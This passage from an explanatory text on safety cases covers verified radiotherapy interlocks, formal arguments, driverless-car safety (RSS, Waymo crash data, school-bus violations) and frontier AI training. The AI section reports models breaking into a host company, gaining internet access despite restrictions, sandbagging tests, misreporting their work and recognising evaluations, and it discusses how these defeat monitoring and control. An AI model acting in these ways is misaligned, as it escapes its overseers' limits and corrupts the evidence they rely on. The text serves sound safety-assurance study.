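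| The sensors and their embedded computers report the angle correctly | Expert review of the documentation |
| The network delivers the message | Expert review |
| The control software orders a shut-off if the angle is out of tolerance | Automatic proof about the code |
| The order reaches the right input of the logic controller | A small program that checks the connection |
| The logic controller passes the order on | Automatic analysis of its circuit-like program |
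| The hardwired interlock cuts the power | Expert inspection of the circuit diagram |

The researchers also wrote a formal model of the machine and used a tool to check that the links together imply the safety property for all sequences of up to ten events. At first they left out the assumption about the network, and the tool found a counterexample in which the network lost the message and the beam stayed on.

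Building the case revealed errors in the software and in the case itself. The software should have treated 0° and 360° as the same gantry angle, but it treated any two angles equally far from 180° as the same, so a gantry at 200° passed the check for a prescription of 160°. The machine's engineers had already found this error in the first production run. They had not told the researchers the details, but the verifier found it too.

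Another error was new to the engineers. According to the manual, a library function's array range included the last element, but the installed version left it out. The control software worked correctly only because of this bug, so installing a corrected library could have stopped the beam from shutting off. Ernst and colleagues had planned a machine-checked proof that the language's interpreter follows a formal definition. That proof would require settling such differences between documented and actual behavior.

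The complete check takes less than an hour on a laptop, so engineers can repeat it whenever they change the software. For the expert reviews, however, it only confirms that the signed statement exists. If somebody rewires the interlock and nobody updates the statement, the check will still succeed. A rule is therefore needed to withdraw the old signature whenever the hardware changes.

### Should a computer check the argument?

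The rover's proofs are evidence inside an argument that people have to judge. The radiotherapy researchers went further by having a computer check the argument itself. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, describes how this could work in general, using the familiar control system with hazards H1, H2 and H3. One of his axioms, slightly shortened, is

good_doc(hazard_doc) ⇒ allhazards(system) = {H1, H2, H3}.

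A reviewer who accepts the hazard analysis adds good_doc(hazard_doc) as a further axiom. If reviewers have also accepted the evidence for each hazard, a theorem prover derives that the system is safe and lists every document the conclusion depends on. The derivation fails if nobody has signed off the analysis of H3, but it still succeeds if the hazard analysis overlooked a fourth hazard.

Other tools also formalize the argument itself. Isabelle/SACM puts the assurance case inside a proof assistant, but Bourbouh and colleagues note that its users must define the meaning of every verification result in one common mathematical framework. CLARISSA, a set of tools for Assurance 2.0, translates the argument into a logic program and searches it for contradictions and gaps.

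In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that this is worth the effort. He separates three things people mean by a "formal" argument: fixed rules for diagramming it, symbols instead of English, and deductive steps. An argument can have all three and still start from a false premise, because a safety claim is about a real machine. Adding a premise that the hazard list is complete makes the next step deductive, but the doubt about that step becomes doubt about the premise.

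Writing an argument in symbols also excludes most managers, operators and maintenance engineers. They need to understand why a system is safe before they change it, but few of them read formal logic. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed formal arguments. Few explicitly claimed a benefit, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence.

Rushby agrees that people must judge the premises, and sees this as a reason to automate the rest. The deductions in a safety case are simple but numerous, and he doubts that a human reviewer would notice a small change that made a sound argument invalid. If a computer checked the deductions, experts could spend their time on questions such as whether the hazard list is complete. This is plausible, but reviewers might instead relax once the argument has passed the computer's check.

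The radiotherapy case gives Rushby some support. The tool could find the missing assumption about the network because the model contained messages that the network could lose. A symbol like good_doc has no such content. As Pernsteiner and colleagues point out, people have to find missing premises themselves when an argument treats its claims as opaque symbols. The researchers also discovered that their model included a relay that did not exist, when they looked for its number to cite evidence about it. They would have needed the same number for an argument in plain English. Most of the benefit of formality in this case therefore seems to have come from modelling the machine rather than from writing the argument in symbols.

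Graydon wants experiments to settle the question. One useful experiment would be to give two groups of reviewers the same safety case, with several false premises planted in it, and tell only one group that a computer had already checked the deductions. If Rushby is right, the group that was told should find more of the false premises in the same time.

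## Driverless cars: arguing for safety on open roads

The inspection rover's designers had no proof that it would avoid collisions, because they had no model of its vision system. Driverless cars have the same problem, and they drive much faster among people whose behaviour nobody controls. A model of a city street, unlike one of a fenced metro line, has to allow for children, cyclists and double-parked vans.

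On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, hit a girl outside her school in Santa Monica, California. According to federal investigators' preliminary findings, she had got out of a car in a queue and was crossing quickly in front of it (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). The taxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. Waymo's own model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

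A car doing just under 16 mph would have stopped in time if it had braked equally hard over the same distance (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). Traffic law doesn't settle whether this was safe driving, because it sets a speed limit and a general duty to take care but no specific speed for passing a queue of cars at a school gate. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is now examining the car's "intended behavior" near schools, which is a question about what the specification should have been.

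Adding a rule for each such case would not complete the specification, because the rules need exceptions. For example, a car must not cross a solid line, except perhaps to get round a broken-down lorry, and then only if nothing is coming.

A more basic problem with perception is that there is no formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera or laser scanner. Engineers therefore can't prove the perception system correct, so they test it on recorded drives that people have labelled. These tests give an error rate for scenes like the recorded ones, but a separate argument is needed to show that the streets will resemble the recordings.

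Planning is easier to reason about. If the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles are taken as given, "keep a safe distance" can be written as a formula.

### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such formulas under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They first argue that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. A car surrounded by traffic in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot ensure that nobody hits it, and it would have to stay off the road to avoid such situations. RSS therefore aims only for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

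It formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, imagine the worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, and during that time it may even be accelerating. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the car in front. The smallest safe gap is

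d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration while it responds, b_min is the least braking it will then apply, and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.4 metres while responding and 57.8 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 43.2 metres, or about 2.2 seconds of driving at that speed.

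The result depends heavily on the parameters:

| Change from the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The rear car responds in 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 63 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 68 m |

The gap will sometimes become too small, for instance when the car in front slows down. The rear car must then make what RSS calls a proper response. During the response time its acceleration may not exceed a, and it must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not start until the gap is safe. The proof is by induction over time. At the moment the gap stops being safe, it is still just large enough for the worst case, so the proper response avoids a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary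 car, and the same argument applies from there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proof by hand. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises their model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion, and proves that there are no longitudinal collisions (those along the lane). It also translates the verified model into Python code while preserving the safety proof, and derives monitors that report when a simulated car departs from the model.

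### What the guarantee leaves to other people

The theorem for a single lane guarantees that a car following the rule never hits the car in front, provided that

- the car in front never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses
- the rear car can really brake at b_min, on this road and with these tyres
- it responds within ρ
- its sensors report the car in front, with the right distance and speed.

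If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule is based on a maximum of 8, the rear car in the example hits it at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the formula gives 37.9 metres instead of 43.2, so the car follows too closely while apparently obeying the rule.

Setting b_max very high would protect against hard braking, but if a car always leaves 68 metres at this speed, other drivers will keep pulling into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the parameters, since these define what one road user may reasonably expect of another. The formula is useful because it makes that choice explicit, but the right values can't be derived mathematically.

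The RSS result also covers only crashes for which the car is responsible. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no accidents, an outcome the paper calls "utopia". On a real road, a car can satisfy RSS and still be in a fatal crash that is somebody else's fault. The result therefore supports the claim that the car does not cause crashes, which is narrower than the claim that it is safe. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that the original rules are not written in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences mechanically.

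RSS does not depend on how a car plans its route, so a neural network could do the planning while a simple run-time monitor checks the gap and brakes when necessary.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing to limit fatal errors to 10⁻⁹ per hour. They say that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would be enough to check this, because at least two independent subsystems detect each object. The arithmetic is plausible, since two subsystems that each fail independently about 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour would fail together about 10⁻⁹ times per hour. But independence is as hard to justify here as it was for Sizewell B's two protection systems. For example, a child hidden behind a lorry is hidden from both the camera and the radar.

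### Waymo's safety case and UL 4600

Waymo's published approach relies mainly on analysis, tests and judgement rather than mathematical proof. Its top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) notes that the same principle is central to ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics, and to SOTIF, its standard for hazards that arise without a fault. The claim allows some remaining risk, so somebody has to decide how much is reasonable.

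The argument splits the possible hazards into several dimensions and sets acceptance criteria for them. Waymo groups the supporting methods into three layers:

- the vehicle's architecture, such as its brakes, sensors and computers
- its driving behaviour
- its operations, which include the staff who support the cars remotely.

Engineers assess every new software version against approval guidelines before it carries passengers. One benchmark for collision avoidance is a model of a sober driver who is watching the conflict, a stricter standard than the average driver. In simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

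A safety argument that relies on simulation also needs an argument that the simulation is valid. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can predict accidents accurately for one version of the driving software and fail for the next. The new version might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, and if no earlier version did this, nobody would have had a reason to model how people react to it. Testing on reconstructed crashes has a similar limit, because those crashes happened to human drivers and a computer may have different ones.

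Waymo has published more of its method than most competitors, but outsiders could not reproduce a particular release decision without also knowing the thresholds, the results and the doubts that remained. An outside auditor examined the remote-assistance programme and found that it followed industry best practice. This is useful evidence about one part of the operations layer, but it doesn't show that every answer from a remote agent will be right.

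UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It asks for claims, arguments and evidence about the whole life of the vehicle, including maintenance, software updates and the behaviour of people nearby. It does not prescribe sensors, a number of test miles or a pass mark. It gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider, and whoever writes the case must deal with each required item or justify leaving it out. An independent assessor then checks the case.

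UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For example, if the case includes the claim that the car always yields at crossings, the company counts the times it didn't. A bad value shows that the claim is false, even if nobody was hurt. This is a practical way to look for defeaters after the cars are on the road.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) argues that approving cars for open traffic requires a safety case with two kinds of argument. The primary argument connects the evidence to the claim, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust that evidence. The confidence argument is needed because even the initial estimate of a risk depends on the engineer's experience.

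### Why mileage came too late

It might seem simpler to drive the cars for long enough and count the deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how long this would take. The US death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free tests used at Sizewell B, showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse takes

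ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would need twelve and a half years.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a car is as safe as a human driver would take only 30 million miles. They assume a death rate about three times as high, and they count the distance in which one death would be expected, whereas 95% confidence requires three times that distance. Together these explain the whole difference. For a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, their figure rises to 30 billion miles. They add that changing a single line of the planning software would in principle restart the count.

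Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's figure. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a driverless Waymo car, fell, and was killed by another vehicle, according to *Data* (2026), a news report on the Phoenix figures. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate includes such crashes too, so this death counts and raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

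Claims about less serious crashes can be tested over far fewer miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 0.8 million miles without one would be enough for the same test. For crashes with serious injuries, the test would take about 14 million miles. The first decision to remove the driver therefore had to rest on other evidence, and crash data could only be used to check it afterwards. Waymo likewise says that the safety case has to support the claim "safe enough" before release, and that the crash figures help to validate it later.

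### The crash record to June 2026

The latest figures cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, using police crash records and estimates of miles driven. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The expected numbers below are how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance.

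| Outcome | Waymo | Expected | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Most of these counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that the Waymo counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and that the human rate is exact. They reflect only chance variation, so they would not reveal a biased comparison.

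The correction for unreported crashes could bias the comparison. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes by human drivers are missing from police records and raises the benchmark to match. Nobody knows whether this national figure is right for these cities, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without the correction.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injury rates, because they have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the miles that Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In response, Waymo makes the good point that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

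Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo offers a partial check, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with recent car models, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, only slightly smaller reductions than against all cars. The check is partial because some drivers of those recent models were still drunk or tired. Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who led the drafting of UL 4600, complains in the Infobae article that dashboards presenting such comparisons can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

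The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial contacts from the federal crash reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes overall. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for them.

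Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than the drivers around them. They are weaker evidence that the next software version will be safe, because the totals pool every version since the service began. They also provide little evidence about driving on freeways or in snow, which these cities rarely get.

The reductions also vary by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. These include crashes in which another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind, which a rule like RSS isn't meant to prevent.

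### School buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round such a bus. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. In Austin, the school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars that autumn. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of these, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

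Waymo updated its software by 17 November. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Texas station that the update had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). By 1 December the district had recorded a twentieth violation. Waymo formally recalled the software that month, and by late January the Austin count had reached 23.

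In one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin, according to investigators. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally during that stop.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA had since opened a query into whether the recall worked, because most of the known incidents happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

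None of the violations known when the recall was announced had caused an injury, according to Waymo, so they do not appear in the crash table. A safety case that relied on crash rates could have looked excellent while a car drove past children getting off a bus. An indicator like those UL 4600 calls for, such as violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses, would have shown the problem directly.

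This hazard also had an unusually clear, one-line specification, "Stay stopped while the signals are on", and it would be easy to prove that the planning software obeys it. The planner could satisfy such a proof and still pass the bus because it received wrong information, once from sensors that couldn't see the lights and once from a remote human agent. The agent is therefore part of the trusted base for this function. One possible fix is to make the car wait beside any stopped bus until both its sensors and the agent indicate that it can go, though this would sometimes hold up traffic behind a parked, empty bus.

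Peña's claim was also the wrong one to make, because a car can be better than human drivers at stopping for buses and still fail to do it reliably, as the other five vehicles suggest. Two weeks is also a short time to support a claim about rare failures.

When a company cannot yet support a safety claim, it can narrow the conditions in which its cars operate. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads at school-run times until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In May 2026, however, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no such incident in Phoenix.

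### Rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they are built around a safety case and a safety management system. A summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs, one of the drafters told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks.

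This gives more responsibility to whoever reads the safety case. An inspector can use a stopwatch and a test track to fail a car that stops too late, but finding the hazard missing from a thousand-page argument takes time and skill. The Nimrod's reviewers did not even open the reports. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

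The UN has two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The global regulation binds American companies only if NHTSA turns it into national rules. NHTSA's main tools are crash reports, investigations and recalls, which it used in the school-bus case after the cars were on the road.

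Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a harder standard than Waymo's comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act is coming into force in stages, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to finish in the second half of 2027. The government already asks companies to prepare a safety case in its code of practice for trials.

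## Training frontier AI models: safety cases without proof

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs. A driverless car only has to drive, and the traffic code covers much of that, but nobody has a specification for everything a frontier model does. Its developers therefore can't prove that it is safe, and they have only recently begun to write structured arguments for its safety instead.

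OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model can score well by cheating, the training teaches it to cheat. OpenAI would like the documents to become full safety cases, but for now it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

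In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access despite the company's restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

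OpenAI doubts that safety cases for frontier models can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so evidence about the old one may not apply. This difficulty does not make weaker evidence acceptable. David Robinson, who left OpenAI after more than three years, argues in an essay that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than the aviation and nuclear industries, although an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any single meltdown (reported in Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*).

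### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's guidelines fall into three groups: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and incident investigations. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the model's later use inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

As a first technical safeguard, people and AI agents look for training tasks that reward cheating and repair them. Automated graders are not allowed to see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers, because punishing the model for writing about cheating might only teach it to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI also wants developers to run models in isolated environments, attack those environments repeatedly to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what the agents do. Monitoring systems look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and if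 nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the affected training run stops automatically.

The operational guidelines determine who decides. The fullest account comes from a Chinese financial news site, where 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
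3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
5. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company pauses every affected run.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the senior managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The dissent report resembles the "unsafe case" that the Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends. The report makes a missing argument harder to overlook, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company whose schedule they would delay. The guidelines partly address this conflict of interest by giving auditors enough access to check the case.

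After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to repeat parts of the training with changes, to find out what caused the behaviour. The company should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings when the investigation ends. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises the list but wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is sensible, because a blocked attempt can reveal a danger before it causes serious harm, as could the duct that ruptured on another Nimrod two years before the fatal fire. He also doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a case built by listing risks can omit one.

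By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases as a process and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Frontier models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test the isolation. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its public release. During research, OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring. Once people are using a model for real work, it needs wider access, so the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

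### Four types of argument

Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for a frontier model's safety into four types in *Safety Cases* (2024):

| Type | Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | A better prompt or tool brings out the missing ability |
| Control | The model might be able to, but the safeguards around it would stop it | The safeguards miss something |
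| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe, but it will behave as intended | It behaves well only when it expects people to be watching |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers share the model's faults |

A developer can use different types of safety argument for different hazards. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could not credibly claim that its models are unable to break into computers, so its training guidelines rely on control and trustworthiness.

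*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components that every such case needs. The scope states which model the case covers, who may use it and under what conditions. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. The arguments explain why the model meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The developer has to start by assuming that the model is unsafe. Showing that it followed its own safety policy isn't enough, because the case must also explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

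In their illustrative sketch, the objective is a probability below 10⁻⁷ per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence would take 46 million years of operation without such an event, by the formula for failure-free tests. Waymo can compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers, but an AI developer can't measure the rate of catastrophes from experience. The argument therefore has to depend on what the model can do, or on what would stop it from causing a catastrophe.

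### An inability argument, worked through

Suppose a company wants to offer a model, M, to the public and to argue that M is no use for serious cyberattacks. Its main claim is: "For one year after release, M, with the tools offered to customers, will not enable anyone to carry out an attack on a well-defended organisation that they could not have carried out without it." The following claims would together support this:

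- To make the difference in such an attack, M would need at least one of ten listed skills.
- The test tasks require no more skill than a real attack would.
- M cannot do the test tasks.
- M did its best in the tests.
- During the year, nobody will get more out of M than the testers did.

The test log directly supports only the claim that M cannot do the tasks, and only inductively. If testers made 300 attempts and all failed, M's success rate is at most about 1.5%, with 99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 similar attempts by customers could still produce about 150 successes. Testers can get stronger evidence from tasks much easier than a real attack. If M cannot do those, it is unlikely to succeed at the harder ones, however often people try.

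The other claims need experts and further experiments. A specialist in cyberattacks has to judge whether the list of ten skills is complete. Even if the list is complete, the test results have three well-known defeaters.

**Weak elicitation** can make a model score below its true ability. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra training or more time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model built for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access. These failures were unwanted actions, not hidden skills, so they are only indirect evidence that tests can miss a skill. But a short test can miss either one if the model needs a long time to show it.

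Testers can reduce this doubt by trying harder than customers will. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that it had trained a copy of its gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before deciding that it was safe to release the model openly. Buhl and colleagues also suggest a safety margin to cover a year of improvements in prompts and tools, as well as some additional training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer needs a new safety case.

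**Deliberate underperformance.** A model may deliberately fail a task it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, observed a model getting some answers wrong on purpose in a chemistry test after reading that it would not be released if it did too well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites the same project for a form of training that reduced such scheming from over 10% of cases to under 1%. That reduction was measured in tests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how reliable those tests are.

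Sandbagging can also be hard to detect. In another 2025 experiment, at the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Training the models on a correct demonstration restored their full performance, which suggests that testers should do this routinely. But these models had been deliberately trained to underperform, and a model that learned to do so on its own might respond differently.

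In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. This weakens any argument that relies on a model's own account of its efforts, though it is not evidence of sandbagging.

**Recognition of tests.** A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, even if nobody trained it to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, which did not cover dangerous skills. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set a limit above which training must stop.

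Testers usually look for either of the last two problems by reading the model's chain of thought, which may be becoming less informative. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warn that the "monitorability of frontier models is degrading". They wrote this in October 2026, a week after OpenAI had dismissed them, and they dispute the dismissals. Wang had co-led the company's safety-case programme, and Korbak had investigated the decline in monitorability. OpenAI itself says that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow.

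A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model without the skill gets a low score with probability 0.95, and a capable model that does its best gets one with probability 0.05. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is then 0.90, so the low score is strong evidence of inability. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and fail on purpose. The probability of a low score from a capable model rises to

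0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.335,

and the measure falls to 0.48. Adding so many tasks that an honest capable model would never get a low score only raises it to 0.52, because a model that fails on purpose can fail them all. The company would do better to spend the effort on finding out whether the 30% is right.

### A criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation originated. They argue that researchers writing about safety cases for frontier models have adopted the term but too little of the method. Clymer and Buhl justify safety cases partly by their use in other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that if safety cases for AI leave out what those industries do, the industries' experience is no longer a reason to use them.

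Their main complaint is that most published proposals assess safety only at release, by testing the finished model. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, rather than because it passed its tests. A safety case for a frontier model should therefore cover the choice of training data and methods, and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

They also criticize details, such as a published template in which test results directly support the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. The worked example above shows how much this leaves out. Another problem is that Clymer and colleagues define hazards too narrowly, concentrating on catastrophes that cost thousands of lives or billions of dollars. A badly specified goal can be a hazard before it does any damage, just as an unguarded blade is a hazard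 when nobody is near it. If developers log only what could plausibly kill thousands, they may ignore the smaller failures that would have warned them.

Some of their objections are weaker. They criticise a proposal to review a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous, alongside the safety case, because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. But the Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends much the same combination. They also discuss the problem that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite. They respond with the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they achieve. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution costs too much, so applying the principle still requires someone to put a finite value on the harm.

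The works that Feakins and colleagues criticise partly address their concerns. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example, but say that a safety case can also inform the decision to begin a training run. Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training. Feakins and colleagues consider this discussion too brief, and object to treating the stages separately when early choices affect later ones. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet their objections, because the safety case comes before the training run and covers its data and graders. But the guidelines stop at the end of reinforcement learning, which is the kind of division that Feakins and colleagues oppose.

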